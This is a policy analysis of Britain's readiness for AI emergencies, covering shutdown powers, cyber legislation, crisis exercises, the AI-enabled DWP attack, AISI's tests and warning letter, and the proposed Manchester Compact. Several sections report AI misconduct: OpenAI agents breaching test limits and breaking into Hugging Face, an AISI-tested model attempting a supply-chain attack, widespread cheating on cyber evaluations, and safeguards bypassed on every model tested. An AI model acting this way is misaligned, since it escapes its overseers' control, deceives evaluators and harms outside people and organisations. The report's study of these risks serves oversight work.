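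Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the bill to create the kind of power CLTR had in mind. It would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. TechRound reported that 11 MPs and Control AI, a campaign group, backed the amendment. Unlike Part 2, it covers threats to national security other than war and terrorism, and companies would know about the power in advance. But a data centre that hosts a rogue agent probably also runs services for hospitals and banks, so switching it off could cause some of the harm ministers were trying to prevent.

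The National Cyber Action Plan has been repeatedly delayed (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). Ministers first meant to publish a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025, then renamed it an action plan, and postponed it in July 2026 when Starmer resigned. After missing another date in mid-November, officials were aiming for 9 December.

The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure will not be allowed to pay ransoms to hackers. Medium and large organisations will have 72 hours to report a ransomware attack. Both measures depend on a National Security Bill that Parliament has yet to pass. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, noted that ministers had dropped an earlier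 idea of making victims get a licence before paying.

The autumn Budget also gave £60 million, out of £154 million for cyber defence, to a national Cyber Shield that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, had outlined in April. According to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, he wanted AI that could find and repair software flaws at machine speed, and he asked AI companies to help build it.

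| Measure | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Temporary emergency laws | In force but never used; under review |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 24-hour incident reports; rules for data centres | Not yet law |
| Shutdown power for AI systems and data centres | Stopping a catastrophic AI risk | Proposed by backbench MPs |
| Reports of AI incidents and near misses | Earlier warning | Under consideration |
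| Ransom ban and 72-hour ransomware reports | Deterring criminals | Announced; needs the National Security Bill |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Defending the wider economy | Due on 9 December |

### Rehearsing a crisis

Exercises can reveal problems that are hard to see in a list of powers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet ministers in a simulated crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyber attacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

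The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They also had no reliable way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer was awkward because the state had funded it, so ministers would have had to admit their own failure. The officials then lost most of their leverage with the open-weight model, because no single company could restrict access any longer.

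Afterwards, they wanted thresholds for escalation, independent experts to evaluate models, and reviews of how exposed essential systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They also found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk worked better than a general warning or saying nothing. International cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

Britain is better placed than the imaginary governments in one respect, because AISI can test models and officials would not have to rely entirely on what a developer told them. It has no obvious advantage on thresholds, because the National Risk Register does not include an AI emergency and so gives officials no public worst case to compare with events. If a company part-owned by the Sovereign AI Unit caused the emergency, ministers could also face the same conflict of interest as in the exercise.

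These findings show what experienced officials struggle with, but not which solutions would work. The scenario also involved criminals misusing a model. An AI system acting on its own would raise other questions, such as whether the developer's staff still controlled it and whether officials could safely use AI in their response.

Less is public about British exercises, although the government promised annual national ones in its National Security Strategy. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reported on a simulated attack on cables and satellites in which firms' plans failed. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, concluded that the country was not ready. The scenario was not about AI, but a real attack like it could also cut British firms off from AI models that run abroad.

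### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test, communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them with the test. Britain did not need emergency powers, because the incident did not threaten serious damage there. But it is a useful case for examining how much British officials would know, and what they could do, if a similar escape went further.

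Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put much the same questions to Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether they were adequate, how confident the government was in developers' safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Five weeks later, the October package only partly answered the question on reporting, by saying that ministers were looking at it.

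None of the measures then under discussion would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the British government. The cyber bill covers attacks on regulated British services, and a reporting duty on victims would have applied only if the agents had reached one of them. Only a duty on developers would reliably cover an escape early, while there is still time to stop it. Britain would have trouble enforcing that duty against a company whose agents and staff were abroad, but it could make reporting a condition of selling to the government.

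After the incidents that summer, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC said that developers needed strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. This is good advice, but developers are free to ignore it. In an article for PoliticsHome, the MP behind the shutdown amendment cited the break-in as a reason for the Lords to take up the "kill switch". The switch would have helped only if the agents had been running on British computers, or if British officials had known which connections to block.

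### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Cyber attacks on Britain were already increasing before AI agents became common tools for criminals. POST, Parliament's research office, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant. Computer Weekly reported that this was double the previous year's number. The Cabinet Office estimates that cyber attacks cost British organisations almost £15 billion a year. These figures do not distinguish attacks that used AI from other attacks.

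The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, and the model plans a step, then uses the result to adjust the next one. The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses but have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

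The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attack on the evening of Thursday 26 November and took many of its online services down as a precaution. That Saturday, it confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). Prime Minister Burnham said the following Monday that AI tools had enabled the attack, but he did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). The government had not named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment.

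The response went fairly well. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes the Prime Minister as saying that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", and the department sent 600 extra staff to its helplines. Payments continued throughout, at about 2.5 million a day, worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The site for Universal Credit, which has 8.4 million recipients, returned on Wednesday 2 December, though new claimants still could not verify their identity online. State pension and child maintenance accounts came back online about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

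In its statement *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the Department for Work and Pensions said that restoring everything too quickly could create a bigger risk. It promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate, and not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. It said there was no evidence so far that it had lost customers' data. According to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a minister told an MP on 3 December that the department had not estimated the total cost.

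The department could act quickly because it controlled the systems under attack and could keep paying people while its websites were down. Preparation elsewhere looks weaker. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences only after the attack, although the officials in the European exercises had wanted one before a crisis. In January the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet a target of protecting all its organisations from known weaknesses by 2030.

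A more successful attack might have stopped the payments as well. Five days without them would have held up about £6.5 billion, which could reasonably count as disruption to the supply of money under the Civil Contingencies Act. Emergency regulations could have helped get cash to people through banks, councils or post offices, but would have done little to repair the department's computers. If the attackers were using a commercial AI model, the company that ran it might have been able to identify their accounts and close them within hours. CLTR wanted officials to have the power to demand that kind of help.

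## The AI Security Institute's warning of November 2026

AISI is the closest thing Britain has to an early-warning system for dangerous AI. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, and he published the letter the next day. The directors relied partly on AISI's own tests and partly on figures that AI companies shared voluntarily. AISI has no legal power to make the companies share anything.

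The government founded AISI so that progress in AI would not leave Britain and the world "caught off guard", as ministers put it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. They also argued that only governments can test models for some dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. For instance, testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon requires knowing which steps are hard.

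### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. On the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth, which made the government a commercial partner of a company whose models it tests.

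The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the defence partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and argued that the models could themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyber attack.

Loss of control stayed in AISI's remit. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In a letter to Parliament, he added that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

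McCallum raised the same possibility for MI5 in October 2025, when he spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human oversight. According to the House of Lords Library, he followed this with "We're on the case". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that a peer quoted his description of the risks to ministers three months later. MI5's usual methods are poorly suited to such risks. Informants and intercepted messages can reveal what a terrorist intends to do with a model but reveal much less about what the model can do, so the government depends on AISI for that.

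AISI is small for such a large job. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in May 2024, when it was also opening an office in San Francisco. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has since recruited leading specialists for less than companies pay. They also report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The October Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street has not said how much of that will go to AISI.

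### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its first overall account of its results in December 2025, after two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Its methods range from automatically marked questions to simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into. It also hires specialists to attack models' safeguards and runs trials that compare people with and without AI help.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
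|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% |
| Length of cyber task with a 50% chance of success | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |

In biology, models had overtaken people with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024. In one trial, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9).

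Self-replication means that a model copies itself to other computers, which it would have to do to escape its developer. The 60 per cent figure is for simplified versions of the steps involved, and AISI had no evidence of a model attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. Models could also deliberately underperform in tests, but AISI had seen them do so only when researchers told them to.

Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

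The AI Security Institute (AISI) considered it plausible that these trends would lead to AGI or "otherwise transformative AI" in the coming years. The National Security Strategy, published six months earlier, had only two words on the subject. But AISI also warned against reading its report as a forecast, and wrote that the report may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. The report made no policy recommendations, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted, so ministers received good measurements but no advice on which results should make them act.

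### How a doubling time works

AISI borrowed its best-known measurement from METR. Experts estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a large set of tasks. AISI then gives the tasks to a model, usually ten times each, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If that length is one hour, the model will usually complete shorter tasks and fail at longer ones. The hour is how long the person would take, and the model may finish in minutes.

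The doubling time is how long this length takes to double. If the length is now L and the doubling time is d months, the length after t months will be L × 2^(t/d). A doubling time of eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 every year, and one of five months by about 5.3.

In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and described this figure as an upper bound. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The table starts from one-hour tasks in mid-2025 and shows when models would be able to complete longer tasks at each rate.

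| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 3 | mid-2027 | autumn 2026 |
| A working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | early 2029 | autumn 2027 |
| A working month (170 hours) | 7.4 | mid-2030 | summer 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 11 | late 2032 | early 2030 |

The gap between the columns grows from less than a year for a day's work to nearly three years for a year's work. A planner who used the December figure would therefore make the largest error in dating the most powerful systems. Both columns assume a constant rate, and the rate has just changed, so neither is a prediction. The same arithmetic would give earlier dates for software tasks, because METR's figure for them was already 12 hours in February 2026.

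A hospital could not use a system that only just met the 50 per cent standard, because it would fail half the time, but a hacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail at the same step every time, but the standard is still closer to what an attacker needs than to what an employer needs.

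### Problems with the tests

Most evaluations limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task, which can make models look weaker than they are. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changed both the models' measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to be moving. Part of any change in the doubling time could therefore come from how examiners run the tests.

A model can cheat in an evaluation by finding the answer through a route the examiners did not intend. It can then get credit for a skill it lacks, although spotting the route is itself a worrying skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. To detect cheating, examiners have to read through what the agent did, which takes longer as the tasks get longer.

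Long tasks are also hard to produce. The Attack Surface, a newsletter on AI security, noted that the trend is becoming harder to measure because few test sets contain tasks that take people several days. AISI staff took five months to design, build and secure "Zero Energy", a simulation of the network of a company with sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it without human help in just over five hours, the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles in under five months, it more than doubles in the time AISI takes to build one such test.

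AISI announced that result on 1 December, the day after Burnham published the letter. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor had carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before, and that there was no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities would slow. It called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated company had no human defenders and the models had none of their normal safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do against an undefended network, not how often they would beat a real security team. The Jakarta Post reported that the speed of progress had surprised AISI, which ministers had founded to prevent such surprises.

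The testing itself can be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. AISI investigated why the model had behaved that way and tightened its security. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but a body that must run dangerous models to warn about them needs containment at least as good as the developers'.

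### Access by consent

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, but neither it nor Burnham addressed the withheld model.

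AISI had regained access to the main American models by October, but the episode shows how this kind of early-warning system can fail. If one developer declines to give access, ministers lose sight of its newest system and cannot compel the company to reconsider. Cavanaugh and Camilleri described AISI's way of working, which depends on access before release, as "under threat".

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made a fuller case on 18 November, less than two weeks before the letter. The Committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not oblige a company to act if AISI considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees. The MPs identified ten gaps in the law, including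 the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or halt a release.

Another of their ten gaps concerns how companies use models before release. Pre-release testing protects the public from a product, but it does much less about a model that its developer has already been using for months to build the next one. This was the danger AISI's directors described to Burnham.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

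Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Their main evidence was about how much AI research AI systems now do.

At Anthropic, Claude models under human supervision did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the company's research, although Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's customer prices, those agents would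 have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures show a real change, but it is easy to read too much into them. A task counts towards the 26 per cent once Claude does more than half of it, so a modest improvement across many tasks could make the figure jump suddenly. OpenAI's figure counts all the work that agents do, whether or not anyone uses it. If a researcher sets ten agents on the same problem and keeps only the best answer, the labour is ten times what one agent would do, but progress increases by much less.

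The directors' argument does not depend on full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Those systems may miss an error that could then affect the next generation of models, which will do even more of the work. Governments may not find out in time, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

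AISI expected that using AI to build AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. It found that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". No known method guarantees that a model always acts as its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report.

The directors hedged their conclusion. In the passage that The Straits Times quotes Burnham reading to MPs, they called themselves "highly uncertain" but thought that, unless something changed, people's means of supervising AI might fall behind what it can do. They said that a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the difficulty models have in interpreting ambiguous results might slow progress. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own internal estimates, and they did not know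 when the acceleration would come or how large it would be.

The warning is useful despite its uncertainty because the directors explained how control could be lost and which facts would make that more or less likely. Ministers could ask every month for an updated version of the 26 per cent figure and for the share of the AI's work that a person has checked. Anthropic has started to publish something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Like AISI's access, all of this depends on the company continuing to agree.

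### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined whether this AI labour makes models improve faster, which the usage figures do not show. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and documents, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

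Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by one unit a month and now improve by two. By METR's estimate, AI would account for more than half of the extra unit. This effect is large but far smaller than the twelvefold rise in agents' work at OpenAI. The two companies may differ, but the contrast suggests that something other than labour, such as computing power or the time experiments take, still limits progress.

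AISI's tests point to a change of similar size. The doubling time fell from eight months to under five, so progress became at least 1.6 times as fast. AISI measured cyber tasks across several companies' models, while METR looked at one company from the inside, so neither result simply repeats the other. Their agreement is probably the best reason to believe that progress has sped up. It is weaker evidence about the cause, which outsiders can study only through what companies let them see.

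Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could see rather little. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote on 27 November to ask why. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company would not give the Committee the missing passages because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (White, 2026). The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify. The concern about helping other developers is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying, but it does not explain why a few MPs or officials could not read the full version in confidence.

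Researchers also disagree about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, and so leads to a runaway process, though most accept that AI can speed up AI development. The Attack Surface described a set of interviews in which 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The other nine did not clearly share that view, so specialists are much more divided than a headline about a "tipping point" implies. Planners could adapt to a one-off doubling of the pace, though it would be uncomfortable. If the pace doubled again with each generation of models, plans based on any fixed doubling time would soon be useless.

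Some people attribute the warnings to salesmanship. Darren Jones acknowledged in September that critics saw "marketing hype" from companies about to sell shares to the public, but he still called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, which is a good reason to discount their usage figures. It is a weaker reason to doubt AISI's tests, and it does not easily explain why Anthropic redacted the most striking evidence.

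### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded quickly. He described the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, on the day he published it. He announced the Cabinet committee on AI at the same session, having already given Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to OpenAI's. The committee is an improvement because AI policy had been scattered across departments, and AISI now has a definite body to send its warnings to.

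He also proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

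Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles at their summit that November. AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Inc. Russia reported that the standards will be voluntary and will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

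The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to meet, because AISI itself says nobody knows how to ensure it. A government could sign up to it sincerely and still be unable to tell whether its companies complied. The second and third require steps companies can already take, such as reporting an escape within a day or admitting an inspector. They would also provide the information needed to judge the first, so negotiators would do well to settle them early.

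The timetable is slow compared with the technology. Between November 2026 and November 2027, the length of tasks that AI can complete would nearly triple at AISI's old rate and grow more than fivefold at the newer one. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

President Trump is the most obvious obstacle. He posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said America had. The Associated Press noted that winning the AI race against China is a top priority for him. The G20 normally works by consensus. Most of the leading developers are American, so a compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over them. But his administration has not been entirely consistent. According to The Star, in May it was considering rules for vetting AI models that had some similarities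 to AISI's approach. The United States might accept technical standards for testing even if the President will not sign anything that mentions guardrails.

### Principles before a bill

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. In its account of his announcement, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the cyber security bill but did not mention an AI bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the lack of a bill, and there was still none by early December 2026.

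There is a sensible argument for this sequence. The companies that build the most advanced models are mostly in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. If Britain legislated alone, a developer might release its models late in Britain or not at all, and the American order of June 2026 showed how exposed Britain is to losing access to them. An early British law might also conflict with whatever the G20 agreed.

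The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended both new domestic laws and an international convention, rather than treating them as alternatives, and opened a separate call for evidence on the convention. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Most developers want British customers and would have to weigh that market against the inconvenience of disclosure, although the condition would not stop a company from building a dangerous model in California.

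Even Anthropic now wants some kind of AI safety law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for one at the end of November, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and delayed the next stage of the company's newest model by six weeks. Britain could not impose a speed limit on an American company, but it could pass a much shorter law giving AISI the right to test any frontier model offered for sale in Britain and requiring the developer to report serious incidents and disclose how much of its research AI performs. Britain would not need to wait for the G20 to pass such a law, which would protect ministers' source of warning if a company withheld another model.

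## Weighing rapid AI progress against near-term threats

Ministers who accept AISI's warning still have to decide how much money, staff time and attention to divert from threats that are already doing damage. Money spent on preparing for superintelligence cannot also replace a hospital's old computers or buy air defence. The government has published no direct comparison of these priorities, and its plans for them differ so much in form that they are hard to compare.

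### The seven cases compared

| Case | Time horizon | Probabilities | Extreme AI outcomes | Who must act | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy 2025 | Next election, with a spending pledge for 2035 | None | Two words on transformative AI | Lead departments, unpublished | £25 million for AI alone |
| National Risk Register | Two years for attacks, five for accidents | For acute risks, so none for AI | No | Lead departments for acute risks, so none for an AI emergency | None of its own |
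| GO-Science scenarios | 2030, with a look towards 2040 | None | Yes, in Take-Off | Departments, if they choose to use the scenarios | None |
| Defence planning | Four years for funding, 2035 for forces, 2055 for trends | None for AGI | Two mentions of AGI, no plan | Ministry of Defence | £100 million out of nearly £298 billion |
| Sovereign AI | 2030 | None | Loss of American models, under study | Sovereign AI Unit and private investors | Up to £2 billion for computing and a £500 million fund |
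| Emergency preparation | Hours to 30 days, renewable | None | Only through a general emergency law | Ministers, with companies' cooperation | £154 million for cyber defence |
| AISI's warning | From 2027 | In words only | Yes | The Prime Minister and AI developers | About $80 million a year for AISI |

Officials have described extreme AI outcomes in most detail in work that nobody is required to act on. GO-Science cannot make departments use its scenarios, and AISI cannot compel developers to do anything. The largest sums for AI go to sovereign computing, where ministers mostly treat AI as something to build or buy. No case includes a probability for an extreme AI outcome, so the Treasury has no figure to compare with the register's figures for floods and cyber attacks.

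### The case for putting present threats first

Present threats, such as criminal attacks on British organisations, are certain to continue next year, and officials can measure the results of spending against them. A minister can tell Parliament how many weaknesses a project has found and fixed, but could not show that £100 million had made a loss of control over AI less likely, because it might never have happened anyway.

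Near-term threats also have known remedies. Attackers who use AI mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, which organisations can address by installing updates, keeping backups and replacing old equipment. Nobody has a proven remedy for a superhuman system that resists control, so a department with a fixed budget has good reason to fund defences against near-term threats.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and global justice, cites a House of Lords committee that thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee accepted, however, that it could not rule out catastrophe, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for a rapid spread of dangerous capabilities. That lack of warning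 makes it riskier to postpone planning for the extreme case.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The Lords' worry about distraction is common, and researchers have tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

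The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently reducing their worry about present harms. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the headlines also slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. It disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so it may well have been chance. However, only the second experiment included British participants (1,500 of them), so the evidence for Britain is thinner than the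 total number of participants suggests.

The experiments also measured public opinion just after people had read some headlines, whereas the Lords were worried about policymakers. It is harder for a department to fund work on two threats than for a person to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

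*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds that some don't follow from the ones before. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI need not mean less concern about its harms.

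British budgets show little sign that concern about catastrophic AI risks is diverting money from near-term threats. Project Frontier, the one defence programme for transformative AI, is very small and starts with ordinary cyber security. AISI stopped working on bias, but largely to focus on other present harms, such as fraud.

Warnings of extinction may not persuade many people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A government that wanted public support for AI preparedness might do better to start with those subjects.

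### The case for the extreme outcome

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that for any risk, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

His argument depends on some mistakes being worse than others. An emergency department admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Ministers waste money if they prepare for an AI disaster that never comes, but the loss could be permanent if they fail to prepare for one that does. Price concluded that those who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof, even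 when they are experts.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify almost anything. Someone could invent an absurd disaster, claim that it would kill everyone and demand money to prevent it, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepted that the objection has force against tiny probabilities but replied that leading scientists in the field put the chance of an AI disaster far higher. If those estimates deserve some trust, the reply supports taking the risk seriously, though it does not indicate how much to spend.

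Preparation is also slow, with the move to new encryption and the cyber security bill both taking years. If a measure takes five years and the danger could arrive in three, waiting for better evidence amounts to deciding against the measure.

### An expected-loss example

Suppose a minister has £1 billion to spend on either ordinary cyber defence or preparation for an AI disaster. All figures here are illustrative.

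Cyber attacks cost the country £15 billion a year, or £75 billion over five years. Spending £1 billion on defence saves 4 per cent of that, or £3 billion. The AI disaster would cost £3 trillion, about a year of British GDP, if it happened in the same five years. The value of preparing for it is £3 trillion multiplied by the chance of the disaster and by the share of that risk the money removes. For instance, removing 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk lowers it to 9.9 per cent.

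| Chance of the disaster | Money removes 0.1% of the risk | Money removes 1% | Money removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £3 million | £30 million | £300 million |
| 2% | £60 million | £600 million | £6 billion |
| 10% | £300 million | £3 billion | £30 billion |
| 40% | £1.2 billion | £12 billion | £120 billion |

Cyber defence is better value if preparation is expected to prevent less than £3 billion in losses. To match cyber defence, preparation would have to remove 5 per cent of the risk if the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, but only 0.25 per cent of the risk if the chance is 40 per cent. Doubling the assumed cost of the disaster would halve both thresholds, and there is no agreed monetary value for a permanent loss of human control.

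Public argument is mostly about how likely disaster is (the rows of this table), but how much of the risk the spending would remove (the columns) matters just as much. Britain does not build the leading models and cannot give orders to the companies that do, so £1 billion spent carelessly might remove almost none of the risk, or even add to it if it intensified a race between states. A minister who thought disaster quite likely could therefore reasonably put the money into cyber defence instead, and a sceptic could support a cheap measure that reduced the risk.

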